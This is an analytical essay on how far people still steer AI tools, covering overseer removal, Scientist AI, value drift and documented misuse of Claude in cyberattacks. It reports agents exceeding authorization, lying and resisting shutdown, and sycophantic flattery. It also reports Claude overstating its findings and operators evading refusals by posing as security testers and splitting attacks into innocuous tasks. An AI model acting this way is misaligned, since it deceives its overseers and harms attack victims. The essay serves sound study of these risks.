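These results compare AI alone with people alone, so they don't measure how much AI helps a human persuader. The help people received in the study was coaching. Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and reading what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. They then argued again without it. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing.

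Hackenburg and colleagues also slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 50 words after about 90 seconds. It then did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about three times as many checkable claims per conversation. A campaigner who chose the position and let the model write the messages would therefore keep the advantage, while one who wrote every message herself with AI advice might lose most of it. This comparison is an inference, because none of the human groups had a model suggesting replies during the conversation.

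### The pressure to remove the person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push users toward letting the AI act without a human overseer. If the overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement in the software can make those decisions more than twice as fast. A rival without an overseer faces no such limit. The essay adds that the gain from replacing the person grows as the AI improves.

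In the ten-hour job, drafting takes eight hours and a person's checking takes two. A machine that checks ten times faster reduces the total to 8.2 hours, so the firm can do 22% more jobs. Once a tool has cut drafting to 0.8 hours, the same checking machine reduces the total from 2.8 hours to one, so the firm can do 180% more. The person checks as fast as before, but the firm now gives up many more jobs by keeping her, so it might accept a checking machine that misses errors she would have caught.

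The essay traces this development in advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. The essay also predicts that users will lose the skills they would need to check the tool's output, as drivers do when they always follow a navigation device.

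According to the essay, laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change in some fields. Speed also helps less where something else limits the pace. A firm whose cells take a week to grow gains little from saving two hours on a protocol.

Software companies have already handed some of their code review to automated tools. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so the company had no obvious sign of harm, but that measure misses many defects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations with AI projects and found a weaker pattern. Pull requests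 with traces of AI authorship typically had a human review rate about 8 percentage points lower than other requests, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor.

### The case for human steering

Other researchers want to design tools that give the person more control over each step. One example is cyborgism, a 2023 proposal for using language models in AI safety research. It starts with models trained only to predict text. Their output draws on broad knowledge but drifts off topic and serves no long-term aim. Most developers treat these traits as faults to fix, but supporters of cyborgism argue that fixing them would produce the autonomous agents that worry safety researchers, and that a person can supply what the model lacks.

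Supporters' main example is Loom, an interface that displays many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user cuts unpromising branches, asks for more from promising ones, and learns how different kinds of prompt steer the model. The model contributes variety and knowledge, but a long series of human choices sets the direction. Supporters contrast this with a "genie", which takes an instruction and returns a finished result by means the user never sees.

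A reader objected that Amdahl's law limits this approach too. Someone replying took this to mean that the human is the slow part, and agreed that fully autonomous AI would eventually win. They still favoured building tools that keep people involved for as long as possible, because it is not yet settled how far human-steered AI can go. Another objection was that nobody can say precisely when a person is still in control of the human-plus-tool system. One supporter agreed that answering this was critical to the project.

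Cyborgism makes most sense where choosing a good direction is the hard part, as in early research, because the time a person spends choosing is then the work itself. The proposal is less convincing for routine production. It also relied on a weakness in 2023 models that has partly disappeared. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, some through agents that completed whole tasks.

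### Inside an AI company

AI developers have early access to the strongest tools and good reasons to use them, so their own research shows how much of the work people have handed to AI. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI had sped up the company's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers still controlled the process and used the models mainly as assistants. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. By its own assessment, OpenAI is making strong progress toward its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028.

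In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The company's progress had accelerated much less. Scores on its index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

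A large individual gain and a modest collective one are compatible. By Amdahl's law, making 52% of the work 12 times faster would make the whole 1.9 times faster. This is only a rough illustration, since computing power and other factors also affect how quickly models improve. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

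In other knowledge work, people still do more than set the goal. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### When the user contributes only the goal

One way to find out what a person contributes besides her goal is to give the tool that goal and accept its first answer every time. If the results are as good as when she selects, edits and checks, she contributes only the goal. If they are better, her selecting, editing and checking make the results worse.

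Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working separately. It tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than the person alone when the person was better. Those experiments used older systems, and many asked people to accept or reject a machine's judgment. As models improve, there may be more tasks that AI does better alone.

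By this test, chess players have already reached the point where they contribute little during a game. A campaigner who uses a persuasive model may be close to that point in text conversations, since she only has to choose which position to argue. The novices in the laboratory were far from it. Programmers are somewhere in between, depending on the age of the code and how precisely someone can specify the task.

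Average performance can understate what a person contributes. An overseer who approves 999 good plans and stops one disastrous plan may seem only to cause delay in a trial of 100. People also often work out what they want by looking at a draft. A driver who rejects a route because it has a toll bridge is still setting the goal, since she hadn't told the planner that tolls mattered. If she always accepts the first route, it reflects only the preferences she thought to enter.

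## What changes when a human supplies the goals

A driver who accepts every route the planner offers still chooses the destination. That choice alone may make her and the planner together safer than an equally capable autonomous agent. Nobody has to write her values in code, she can stop or turn round, and her goals are probably the kind other people know how to deal with.

### Why a human source of goals might be safer

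Goals are hard to specify for a machine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to drafting laws without loopholes. People with enough to gain find ways to obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and a capable agent could do the same with a written goal. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case. Even a perfectly written goal might not help, because an agent can learn a different goal and still behave well throughout training and testing, so the problem shows only after its release.

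The driver can also misstate her request, for example by forgetting to tell the planner that she dislikes tolls, but she can correct it when she sees the route. Her mistake affects only that request, unlike a mistake in an agent's goal, which affects everything the agent does.

The driver can also stop. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, so Bengio and colleagues expect agents with very different goals to resist shutdown, and to deceive people if that helps. A planner without goals has no reason to resist when the driver closes the app. The driver may not want anyone to stop her, but she needs sleep and fuel, and the police are experienced at stopping drivers. She may also change her mind, which is a further safeguard unless the harm is irreversible and she notices it only afterwards.

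Human goals fall within a familiar range. Most people want comfort, status and security for their families, and hardly anyone wants to kill everyone. Courts and contracts exist to handle even greed and revenge. An agent with an arbitrary goal might want something no institution is prepared for.

Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI agent with superhuman abilities and only ordinary human moral flaws could be seriously dangerous. They were writing about agents, but a person with a strong enough tool could be dangerous for the same reason, since they would combine the same flaws with similar abilities.

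### A tool designed to have no goals

All of this assumes that the tool only forwards what the user wants. That is an assumption about the tool's design, and current systems do not always meet it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, recounts several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorized. He traces the problem to training. Developers first train a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and then reward it for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. One result is flattery, in which the model confirms a false belief the user already held. A flattering model can appear to serve the user's goals perfectly, although its training has pushed it toward winning approval.

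Bengio and colleagues designed their alternative, Scientist AI, to explain the world without trying to change it. One part of the system generates theories that could account for the data. The other takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. If a driver asked whether snow would close a mountain pass on Friday, the system might return a probability of 0.7. It would carry no memory from one question to the next and have no preference about whether the pass closed.

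*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might train such a system. They would first rewrite most of the training text as records of who said what. "Red is the best color" would become "a certain person said that red is the best color," and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. It would then treat a threat or a plan in the text as evidence about its author, not as a pattern to imitate. Developers would also score the system only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after someone uses its answers, because a system rewarded for long-run accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable.

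The paper proves a limit on the chance that this training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the researchers group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers expect R to be small because a difficult harmful plan would require many coordinated wrong answers, and C to be small because the training never rewards harmful effects. The reassurance depends on both expectations being right. The paper also sets requirements for rewriting the text but doesn't supply a finished method.

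A predictor without goals can still influence events through the people who read its answers. An election forecast may change how people vote. Several forecasts might each come true if published, in which case accuracy alone can't determine which one to give. The 2025 proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the 2026 paper, separate code chooses among the self-fulfilling answers, using rules that people can inspect. Whoever writes those rules supplies part of the goal, even if the user never hears of the rules.

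Bengio and colleagues concede that their design would not prevent misuse. Someone could ask Scientist AI for help with a weapon or propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A few lines of code could automate the questions, as in Tallinn's oxygen example. The researchers propose that a second copy of the system estimate the probability that an answer leads to harm and withhold the answer if the estimate is too high, but they say technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties. The 2026 guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. If the proposal works, it removes the danger posed by the tool's own goals but not the danger posed by the user's.

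### How much small differences in values matter

Even an honest, well-meaning user might have goals that become harmful when a tool optimizes them hard enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, reaches this worry by applying an argument about AI to people. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could be worth almost nothing if it lost just one element of what people care about, even if it kept most of the rest. Without boredom, for example, people might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience. On this view, an AI whose values were close to human ones could produce a future as worthless as one full of paperclips.

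Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for this claim is a version of the Goodhart effect. Two sets of values can agree about the outcomes people normally choose among but disagree about strange outcomes that only a very powerful search would find. The best outcome by one set may then be no better than a random outcome by the other. This reasoning isn't specific to machines, so it should apply to any two people whose values differ.

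Suppose two people agree about ordinary outcomes, but one outcome in a million is strange, and the first person prefers it to everything else while the second finds it worthless. If a tool picks the first person's favourite from 100 random outcomes, it will select a strange one about once in 10,000 attempts. If it picks from ten million, it almost certainly will. The selection has risen from 3.6 nats to 15.1. The second person was nearly always satisfied and now almost never is, although neither person's values have changed.

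Other kinds of disagreement are much less harmful. Suppose the two people's scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. An outcome three standard deviations above the mean for one person is then, on average, 2.7 above the mean for the other, and a harder search keeps helping both. The argument therefore depends on people's values diverging at the extremes, not merely differing.

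Carlsmith offers some evidence that human values diverge when taken to extremes. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity, because people developed all of them from the same cases. At the extremes, one system recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin and another recommends singing hymns forever in cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, are in many ways like negative utilitarians, who want above all to prevent suffering. But with unlimited power, the first group might aim for a universe full of bliss and the second for an empty one. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster.

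One hope is that such people would come to agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. He points to Yudkowsky's reason for doubting that AI systems would reach human values through reflection, which is that failed predictions correct false beliefs but nothing similar corrects a choice of goals. People also start from different places, and much of what they want is for themselves or their families.

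Taken literally, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with great power, and perhaps not even their future selves, since reading a book or falling in love can slightly change a person's values. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than a paperclip maximizer would, and that the premises can be questioned at many points.

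Shared human nature might keep the differences between people's values harmless. Carlsmith grants that people have similar bodies, brains and upbringings but says that nobody has shown this similarity to be enough. He also quotes Katja Grace's observation that programs that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose, even though a face without one no longer looks like a face. This supports the optimistic view, because human values could similarly be fragile in principle even if the differences between actual people rarely remove anything essential.

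People can also compromise. A commenter on the essay argues that if adding powerful beings with different values always made a person worse off, population growth would too. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, but allows that the newcomers might be warlike or unite against everyone else. Carlsmith says that people live together partly by never finding out what the others would do with total power. That arrangement breaks down if one user's tool is so strong that the user no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

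For most users, the best reply to the fragility argument may be that their ambitions are limited. The argument imagines an optimizer rearranging all the matter it can reach, while a driver who wants a shorter commute is content to leave nearly everything as it is. But the best way to reach a modest goal can still be drastic, as the advice about the paperclip factory was in Veedrac's story, so the user has to be content with a modest method too. Carlsmith raises another difficulty. If human goals are safe because people eventually have enough, developers could perhaps build an AI that also eventually has enough. Safety would then depend on the goals being limited, and it would matter less whether a human supplied them.

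### Unfamiliar choices and ordinary self-interest

A user's judgment could also fail when nobody else's values are involved. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, has argued that human judgment may stop working well in unfamiliar situations, much as machine-learning systems do on data unlike their training data. The driver knows what she thinks of toll roads, but she probably has no settled opinion about a treatment that would remove her capacity for grief. If a tool told her how to get that treatment, she could sincerely say yes, and the tool could pass on her answer accurately, even if she would have rejected the idea after a year's thought.

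When a person supplies the goals, her values may not answer every question that a strong tool makes urgent. This weakens the claim that nobody needs to write human values down because the person using the tool already has them. Unlike an agent with a fixed goal, she can notice that she is unsure and wait. How much this helps depends on whether the tool presents new choices faster than she can think about them, and whether competitors leave her time to think.

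Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and economics, expects a more mundane problem. He predicts that if developers build AI that does what people want, people will mostly use it to increase their own consumption. He cites 2019 data in which gifts and charity make up just 3.1% of a typical American household's spending. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, and most still spend their money on themselves, their families and their friends. Barnett argues that such AI would in effect greatly multiply people's wealth without changing what they buy with it.

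Barnett accepts that selfishness can be harmless, since people who spend money on themselves can all become happier, but he worries about those who have no say in the spending. He notes that many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but continue to eat meat because giving it up would be a sacrifice. A human-plus-tool system could work exactly as its user intends and still increase that kind of harm, even if the user doesn't want anyone to suffer.

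Wei Dai replied that selfish desires may be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone is much richer, and that most of the remaining resources would then go to wider moral aims. He is more worried about moral, philosophical and strategic mistakes, including wars and wasteful races. Barnett answered that people are much richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. Past spending can't settle this, because nobody has yet been rich enough to test whether selfish wants run out. If Barnett is right, human goals are safer than an arbitrary agent's mainly for tool users and the people they care about.

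Another reader suggested that people might buy an AI that tricked them into following their exercise plans, or build one together that restrained their selfishness. Such users would be asking a tool to change their later choices, and a tool might also do this without being asked.

### Whether the goals stay the user's own

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a tool can alter its user's goals even if it is truthful and has no hidden aims. By agency they mean a person's continuing ability to choose among worthwhile goals and achieve them. They describe a system that follows human intent as one that recommends the action a with the highest score:

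recommended action = the a that maximizes E(H(a), I)

Here, I is what the person intends, H(a) is the value she would give the action, and E is the system's estimate of how acceptable she would find it. Mitelut and colleagues argue that the system's recommendations also influence I, which the usual picture of AI safety treats as coming from outside the system. They expect capable systems to learn to simplify people's goals, because simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy.

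The formula doesn't establish that last step. If I is fixed, the system gains nothing by changing it. A system would have a reason to simplify the user's goals only if it also counted her future approval, because a person with simpler goals is easier to please later. Bengio and colleagues propose training that is meant to remove that reason by never rewarding an answer for its effects on the person who reads it.

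The simulations are more troubling because they don't require the system to have any such reason. In the first, a person chooses at random among four actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other three give 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, and 100 a hundredth of the time, respectively, so all four average 1. After each of 10,000 choices, a program moves its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way toward the latest reward. The program should not favor any of them. Over ten runs, however, it ranked the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because occasional large rewards make some estimates swing more widely than others.

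Mitelut and colleagues then let the value the person placed on each action drift at random, as it might in ordinary life. Without an AI, she kept using all four actions. Next, they added an AI that recommended whichever action she valued most and slightly raised the value she placed on it. Each nudge was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but after 10,000 steps she was choosing almost nothing else. Her total reward was also higher than without the AI, so the AI would have looked successful in a survey of user satisfaction. When the AI knew only her original values, her choices still narrowed, but less.

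Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing in the same direction. If 10,000 random influences each have a typical size of 1, they mostly cancel and leave a typical shift of about 100. The same number of nudges of 0.005, all in one direction, add up to 50. The AI also recommends an action more consistently as that action pulls ahead.

The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for people: every recommendation makes the person like the action more, she never gets bored, and no friend suggests anything else. The researchers chose the size of the nudge instead of measuring it. In the model, a person who has lost her freedom looks the same as one who has found a favourite restaurant.

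Most importantly, the nudges don't wear off. If each shift faded by 1% per step, the nudges would level off at a total of 0.5, while the random influences would typically move her valuation by about 7, and the AI would hardly matter. Later evidence on persuasion partly supports fading. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the models' effect on people's policy views had disappeared by the later follow-up. But those conversations were single attempts to persuade, and someone who consults a tool every day might receive the next nudge before the last one has faded.

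Mitelut and colleagues' remedy is to make the system protect the user's options as a separate aim. It would score an action by adding up the value of every goal still open to her, after multiplying the value of any goal the action makes worse by a penalty weight ζ. Suppose she has two goals worth 5 each, and ζ is −10. An action that raises one to 12 and lowers the other to 1 scores 12 − 10 = 2, so the system would do nothing, which scores 10. But because ζ multiplies only the value a goal has left, an action that raises the first goal to 12 and destroys the second completely incurs no penalty. It scores 12, so the system would choose it. Protecting people against the most serious losses would require a different formula. In their simulation, the researchers instead set a fixed limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option, which kept all four options in use.

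One reader of the forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that wanting to have choices is itself a human value, so an AI that had properly learned what people want would preserve their choices. The reply was that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink. Another reader noted that cities, capitalism and mass media already reduce people's control over their lives. A tool should therefore be compared with those influences, not with a person whose goals nobody has shaped. Even so, a tool that shapes its user's preferences weakens her ability to change course. If using a route planner has led a driver to prefer motorways, she will approve the motorway routes it offers and see no reason to turn it off.

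## Misuse: when the user's goal is harmful

Making a tool more accurate doesn't prevent misuse, because it helps a malicious user cause the harm she wants. Few people want to cause serious harm, and many of those who do lack the skill, money or helpers. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, worry that AI removes these obstacles, so that one motivated person could do what once took a team of experts. Misuse could then increase even if AI gave no one a new motive.

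### Counting capable attackers

A simple model multiplies three quantities:

expected capable attackers = people with access × share with harmful intent × share of those able to act

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people use a tool and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to cause a particular serious harm. If 1% of those 100 could manage it, there is one capable attacker. If a better tool raises that share to 20%, there are 20, although nobody has become more malicious.

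The last share has to refer only to people who intend harm. Many biologists could do harm with what they know, but hardly any want to, so counting them would make the result far too large.

How much a tool raises the share of would-be attackers who can succeed depends on what stops them now. Suppose the harm takes five steps, and a would-be attacker has a 40% chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If the tool raises the chance at each step to 72.5%, the chance of completing all five becomes 20%. There are then about 20 times as many capable attackers, although the chance at each step has less than doubled. If instead four of the steps are easy and the fifth stops 99 people in 100, help with the easy steps adds almost nothing. If the 1.4-fold gain estimated for a typical task in the novice laboratory trial held for a whole attack, the number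 of capable attackers would rise by 40%.

The model also provides little information about attackers who were already capable. A state intelligence service counts as capable without the tool, but the tool lets it attack more targets at once, so a forecast of harm also needs the number of attempts per attacker.

Multiplying also misses accidents, as *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) points out in a study of accounts that Anthropic banned. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which an inexperienced user, experimenting with a coding tool, accidentally produces a working attack program that can spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, so that factor is zero and so is the product, even though the program exists. The paper therefore adds separate scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The total helps investigators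 decide where to look, but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The product is still better for estimating how many deliberate attackers to expect.

### Who decided what

Anthropic has published several accounts of people who misused Claude, its family of AI models. In most of them, the AI carried out steps as well as recommending them, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's definition, though people still set the goals.

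Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into computer networks and steal data. In one month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded $75,000 to $500,000 from each victim, occasionally more. The criminal supplied the goal, a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorized security testing. Claude worked out how to get into the networks and which data to take, used the victims' financial records to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. If the criminal accepted Claude's first answer every time, they may have contributed little beyond the goal.

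The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, earning money for the state's weapons programmes. Such workers once needed extensive technical training, but according to Anthropic, these workers appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without AI. If that is right, Claude enabled them to commit a fraud they could not have carried out without it, as the attacker model predicts.

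*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. AI News reports four to six critical human decisions per campaign.

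In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator therefore did between 1% and 14% of the work, measured by time. Anthropic estimated that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the effort over the whole operation. By Amdahl's law, if Claude's part took none of the operators' time, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check everything Claude claimed. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work.

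Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful work, so the operators pretended to be employees of security firms running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked like legitimate security work. The harmful goal appeared only in how people had combined the tasks, so inspecting them separately would not have revealed it, just as inspecting the actor and critic separately did not reveal the incentive.

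Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. In Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, some researchers call Anthropic's account overstated or even made up. Critics complained that Anthropic had released no technical indicators, the traces of an attack that others can look for on their own systems. Without them, outsiders had little means of checking the 80% to 90% figure. Critics also said that existing detection methods would probably catch the open-source tools the group had used, so defenders had nothing new to do.

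The second complaint could be right even if Anthropic's account is accurate. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on common tools, but it draws the opposite lesson, that other groups could easily copy the method. It has since answered part of the first complaint by publishing indicators for several later cases.

A break-in at Mexican government agencies is the best documented case of 2026, because a company that doesn't make AI models investigated it. *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the security startup Gambit Security found a hacker had used Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft. The hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so this can't be a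 count of living residents. Gambit estimates that Claude Code generated and executed about 75% of the remote commands on the agencies' machines, according to TechRadar. The hacker sent the harvested data to an OpenAI model, which turned it into 2,597 intelligence reports.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes the researchers' finding that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts. The number of attackers and the length of the operation remain unclear. Claims Journal's early report described one unknown user working for about a month, while Live Science later described a small group that attacked nine agencies over two and a half months. The AI companies' own reports are also limited, because the attackers used models from two companies and neither could have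 seen the whole operation from its own records.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the clearest example of one person doing a team's work is a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The whole campaign ran on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist paid nothing for the AI. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, then used data from these break-ins and older leaks to build a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name.

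Anthropic compares this activist with criminal gangs and a Russian espionage group, and concludes that attackers now differ more in intent than in sophistication. In nearly all these operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

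### What models can do and what people have done with them

These cases show what people did with particular models, so they are poor evidence of how much the strongest models could help an attacker. Tests of the models are equally poor evidence of what attackers have done.

Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models, which is a weaker claim than saying they do help. Anthropic calls the evidence uncertain and says it added stronger safeguards to Claude Fable 5 as a precaution. The assessment for computer security is more definite. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that cyber capabilities were doubling in six months on its evaluations. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues rated Claude Mythos Preview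 close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting weaknesses. All of these are a developer's assessments of its own products.

Known misuse has mostly involved weaker models. In the cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that Anthropic disclosed, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only exception was an attempt to copy a stronger model's abilities. This may be because the safeguards on the stronger models worked, attackers lacked access to them, or Anthropic missed some cases. We can't tell from the disclosures which explanation is right.

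Guru and colleagues studied many more users, examining 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69% used Claude to develop attack tools or other capabilities. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had entered, and this group had the highest average risk scores.

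Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. That fits the idea that AI makes up for missing skill. But the researchers included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so we can't use the figures to estimate what share of all users have harmful intent, which is the least certain number in the attacker model.

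Propaganda campaigns can produce a lot of text with little effect. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for paying clients. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic examined attracted little visible interest from real readers. Of all the influence campaigns it found, those broadcast by state media had the widest genuine reach. Participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were already talking to the model, but a propagandist has to find an audience first, and making text easier to produce does little to help with that.

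Biology is the field where people most easily confuse the ability to cause harm with actual misuse. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support either medicine or weapons. One researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safety filters blocked the work on stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the older models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. In another case, someone used the more capable Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

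The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic did not claim. Anthropic wrote that it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and it described the cases as evidence of dual-use research by people who evaded its access rules. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

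Anthropic mentions a historical case that poses a problem for the attacker model. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A tool used by one of these researchers would be helping someone with an innocent goal, even though the people directing the programme had a harmful one. Counting users with harmful intent would miss nearly the whole programme, and so would questioning the users, because they would sincerely describe their goals as innocent.

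### When defenders have the same tools

The main reply to the misuse argument is that defenders also get stronger. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is one of its best-known supporters. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning in podcast interviews about AI risk, including one with LeCun. He argues that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. If an AI system tries to persuade someone, he expects that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart, to block the attempt like a spam filter. He also expects advances to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

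Koçak and colleagues compare his reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Yampolskiy says people can recover from mistakes in computer security but get no second chance with an existential risk. The two men agree that human extinction is unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy's argument is about controlling AI itself, but the question of recovery matters just as much for misuse.

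Defenders have the best chance when they can repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defenders use an AI tool to find and repair 95 of them. An attacker who then searches independently and equally well will probably find four or five of the remaining five, and one may be enough to get in. But two people using the same tool may find mostly the same flaws. In the extreme case, the attacker finds only flaws that the defenders have already repaired. When both sides have equal tools, whoever searches first therefore has the advantage, and a software maker can search its own program before releasing it.

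A better search for software flaws doesn't protect an organization that hasn't installed the repairs already available. Anthropic says the 2026 operations relied on familiar methods, including stolen passwords, deceptive emails and devices without the latest updates. But attackers do sometimes look for new flaws. One Chinese-speaking group ran a continuous research programme with Claude that found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the French-speaking activist entered several websites through an undocumented flaw.

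Defenders also need time. In some of the 2026 cases, break-ins took only two or three hours. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the full operation, though it banned accounts as it found them. The Russian group in the 2026 report used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious programs. If one could, the agents rebuilt the program until it passed. Security companies have long relied on attackers needing weeks to get round each new detection. Anthropic thinks that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", do this faster than defenders can produce new detections.

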